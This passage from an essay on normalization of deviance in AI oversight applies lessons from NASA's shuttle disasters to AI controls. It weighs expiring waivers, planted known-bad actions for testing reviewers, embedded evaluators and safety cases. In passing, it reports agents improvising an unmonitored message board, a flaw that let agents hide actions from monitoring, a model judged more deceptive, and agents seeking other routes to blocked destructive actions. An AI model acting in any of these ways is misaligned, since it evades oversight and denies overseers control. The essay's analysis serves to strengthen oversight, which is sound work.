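Which measure helps depends on why people are checking less. A written copy of the rule helps a team that has forgotten it, but not one that knowingly breaks it to keep up with a rival. An authority that can stop the work helps in both cases.

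### Records, waivers and the burden of proof

The imaginary software team could use a one-page form as its written standard. Anyone who wanted to reduce oversight would fill in the January rule, the current rule and the proposed rule. A new recruit could also learn from the form that an earlier rule had existed.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 most critical items, and had left more than 36 percent of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. An expiry date would have forced a review, but a review can be a formality. Mulloy had to address the O-ring constraint before every launch, and he waived it six times in a row. Renewal therefore has to depend on new evidence, and another safe flight should count only if it tested the thing in doubt.

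Expiring permissions would be easy to try with coding agents. A company could set its engineers' standing rules in Claude Code to lapse after 30 days and require a written reason to renew any rule that covers a whole programming language. If renewal were just another prompt, though, tired users would probably approve it too.

One measure is to put the burden of proof on those who want less oversight. This rule would have changed the argument on the evening before the *Challenger* launch, because Thiokol's managers would have had to show that a joint at about 31 degrees would seal, and they had no data to do so. But nobody can prove that an AI agent is perfectly safe. Unless a team agrees beforehand how much evidence is enough, either the rule will block every change or whoever argues hardest will win.

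### Getting people to report near misses

US aviation has collected reports of near misses through the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration and removes the names of those who report. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Both protections give people less reason to keep quiet. But people can report a near miss only if they recognize it as one, and the experiments on lucky escapes suggest that they often don't.

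In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues used NASA data and experiments and found that people recognized near misses more readily when they thought their project was important and when their organization emphasized safety. Managers can influence both conditions. But the shuttle was one of NASA's most important projects, and its managers talked about safety constantly, so these conditions were not enough to stop foam loss from becoming routine. Recognizing a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. At OpenAI, responders recognized the agents' improvised message board in June 2026, but the evaluation continued.

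### NASA's independent technical authority

The Columbia Board recommended giving an independent engineering authority, instead of the shuttle's managers, control of the shuttle's technical requirements and the sole power to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under this arrangement, the shuttle program could not on its own have downgraded the foam loss on STS-112 to an "action".

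One of the Board's models was SUBSAFE, which the US Navy created after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. SUBSAFE has a limited set of clear requirements, and its managers allow few exceptions. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. This is encouraging, although the Navy also had money and authority that many organizations lack.

Before it resumed flights, NASA created a technical authority under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to specialists called warrant holders. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it replaced this centralized system with one that ran through the engineering and safety organizations of its field centres. The new system still kept technical decisions separate from program management.

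A dispute over launching the shuttle *Discovery* tested the new arrangement. In July 2005, on the first flight after the *Columbia* accident, its fuel tank shed a large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flying for almost a year. At the readiness review in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because other foam on the tank could still come off. O'Connor had deferred to the shuttle's managers over the pictures of *Columbia*, but this time he objected formally. Griffin overruled both men, arguing in part that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the orbiter. *Discovery* launched on 4 July and returned safely.

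In 1986 the officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' dispute, but because of the reform, the head of NASA heard the objection in 2006 from two of his most senior colleagues. He still made the final decision, and the schedule was again among the reasons for flying. NASA completed 22 missions after *Columbia* without losing a crew, too few to show that the reforms worked. The same calculation used for the earlier flights still gives an upper limit of about 13 percent on the loss rate.

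### Indicators for auditors

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that AI companies regularly collect figures that would reveal whether their controls are loosening together. An auditor would look at:

- the share of agents' activity that monitoring covers, and the time between an alert and an intervention
- the number of code changes that agents produce compared with the reviewers' capacity, along with spot checks of the reviews
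- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandboxes.

The age of an exception matters because one that staff granted for a week may still be in force a year later. A published safety framework cannot show how long exceptions have lasted, and the regulations that Carlucci and colleagues examined do not generally require companies to disclose such figures. Because the details could help an attacker, Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish only totals or redacted figures and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

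Most of these figures describe the conditions for good review. A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss a harmful change, so a company also needs to test whether reviewers catch such changes.

### Planting known-bad actions

Suppose a company's security staff secretly add 50 known-bad actions to the reviewers' queue each quarter, such as a command that copies customer records to an outside address. A separate control prevents these actions from running even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 in the first quarter and 30 in a later one. The company has no incidents in either quarter, but the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 90 to 60 percent.

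If the reviewers were still as good as before, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in a thousand. A fall from 45 to 42, however, could easily be luck. Catches could therefore go from 45 to 42, 39, 36, 33 and finally 30 without any single quarter looking alarming, so the company should compare every result with the first quarter as well as the previous one.

It should also decide in advance what happens when the rate falls. For example, it could withdraw some of the agent's permissions whenever reviewers catch 40 or fewer. Reviewers whose true rate was still 90 percent would score that low by chance only about once in 40 quarters.

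Airports run a similar test, using software to insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, and Anthropic's experiment with hired testers did the same kind of thing. The method measures only the kinds of harm its designers think of, and results are comparable only if the planted actions stay equally hard to spot. The planted actions should also come with convincing explanations, because Carlucci and colleagues warn that even a careful reviewer who reads an agent's explanation first may check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently.

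### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers have not spent months getting used to a company's anomalies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic had begun to do this by 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work and would publish its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the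 part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme with four organizations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

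This falls short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes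 it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The limits on evaluators' access to messages and conversations are an especially serious obstacle to detecting norm drift, because evaluators need both to learn why staff accepted an anomaly. A six-week review is also too short to see standards change from one quarter to the next. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years could adopt the staff's idea of what is normal.

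The Straits Times reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, found problems in OpenAI's safeguards, including a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

Evaluators may not report everything they find, partly because a company can deny them future access. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, notes that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs. METR acknowledged that concern about being invited back had influenced some judgements while it was drafting and redacting its report, but it stood by its main conclusions. Singh wants evaluators to have the right to examine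 company decisions and to have their access protected when their conclusions are unwelcome.

Financial ties raise a similar problem. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

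### Safety cases before training continues

Embedded evaluators can describe how a company makes decisions. Requiring a safety case would make the company justify a decision before acting on it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied this idea to AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

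卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process is supposed to work:

1. The training team argues that its alignment work, sandboxing and monitoring are adequate.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders from research and safety, along with the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
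4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time during the run, training pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The automatic pause would remove the need for staff to decide to stop, a weakness that the events of June exposed. The dissent report also gives one person the job of objecting, which Boisjoly and McDonald had to do on their own initiative. But everyone with a veto works for the company and shares its interest in finishing the run. Singh proposes that OpenAI's safety team be able to withhold approval for a restart, and that the company record its evidence and reasons so that others can examine them.

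OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice in September. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. This is the company's own account, and it does not show how well the process works.

A safety case can fail to test confidence in an uneventful record when the people preparing it already share that confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated the work as paperwork and assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

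OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Its head of safety systems described the model as more deceptive than the previous one, according to an interview quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Comparing a model with its predecessor works well when the decline is sudden, but if it were the only test, standards could still slip through a series of declines that were each too small to notice. A fixed minimum would prevent this. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027, which could set such a minimum for all three.

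### Brandwine's objection to human approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security who has lectured on normalization of deviance since at least 2017, doubts that people can keep up the standard. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compares approving an agent's actions with working in an emergency room, where a new nurse responds to every alarm but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones. He expects approvers to do a good job at first, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

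Brandwine offers an analogy, but the decline in refusals during Anthropic's experiment supports him. His objection also applies to some of the remedies, because written standards and expiring waivers do little good if the person applying them has stopped reading.

Amazon's alternative relies less on approval. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs show what it did and on whose behalf, and whoever deployed it is responsible for any damage it causes. The company also prohibits certain destructive actions, caps each agent's privileges and generates narrower permissions for each task. Fatigue does not weaken these limits, although the people who maintain them can grant exceptions. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database may still look for another way to do it, and Brandwine reports much better results when people also explain why the action would cause harm.

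Holding deployers responsible encourages them to take care beforehand, but it does not give them the means to prevent harm. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures that others shaped. They argue that nobody can intervene usefully without adequate knowledge of the agent, a clear enough view of its work and real control over it. Companies tend to supply a button for intervening but neglect these conditions.

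Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why a person who only approves results can miss a failure. Researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, but its answer happened to fall within the accepted range, so anyone who checked only the output would have approved it. Reading everything is also impractical. In another study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

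Passi and Singh would divide the work of oversight between the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them. Builders should show users the few signs that matter for a task and let them set limits before it starts. Organizations should give the people responsible for oversight enough time, training and authority, and secure the right to audit the builder's records after an incident. Sharing the work would relieve the single approver, but it could also create gaps where each party relies on the others, as Rasmussen found in accidents such as the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Planting actions that should be caught would help test whether shared oversight catches more than the single approver did.

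### When the standard should change

Keeping an old standard can weaken oversight. If the software team gives its agent a disposable copy of the files, engineers can discard any mistake before it affects the real ones. Approving every edit to the copy would then protect almost nothing and would tire the engineers before they reached a decision about a payment. The January rule was meant to prevent lasting damage, and the team can change it while keeping that aim.

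Better models can also require a stricter standard. Carlucci and colleagues propose requiring companies to match their safeguards to a model's actual capabilities. If a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, the company would have to strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can handle.

Analysis and signatures do not by themselves distinguish a deliberate revision from drift. NASA had both in 1984, when it accepted O-ring erosion up to a calculated limit. But its engineers looked for a limit only after they had found the damage, and they chose one that allowed the flights to continue. A team that wants to revise its standard deliberately can guard against this by taking several steps:

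- It records the original rule, the harm that the rule was meant to prevent and what has changed since.
- Before running any tests, it decides which results would make it keep the rule.
- It applies the new rule only to the model, tasks and permissions that it tested.
- It gives someone who doesn't benefit from the change the power to refuse it.
- It names the events that would bring the old rule back, such as a new model or a fall in the number of planted actions that reviewers catch.

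The team could meet all these conditions for edits to the disposable copy and then stop approving those edits. The revision would not cover the live customer database, where a mistake could do lasting damage, so the engineers would still have to approve the agent's actions there.
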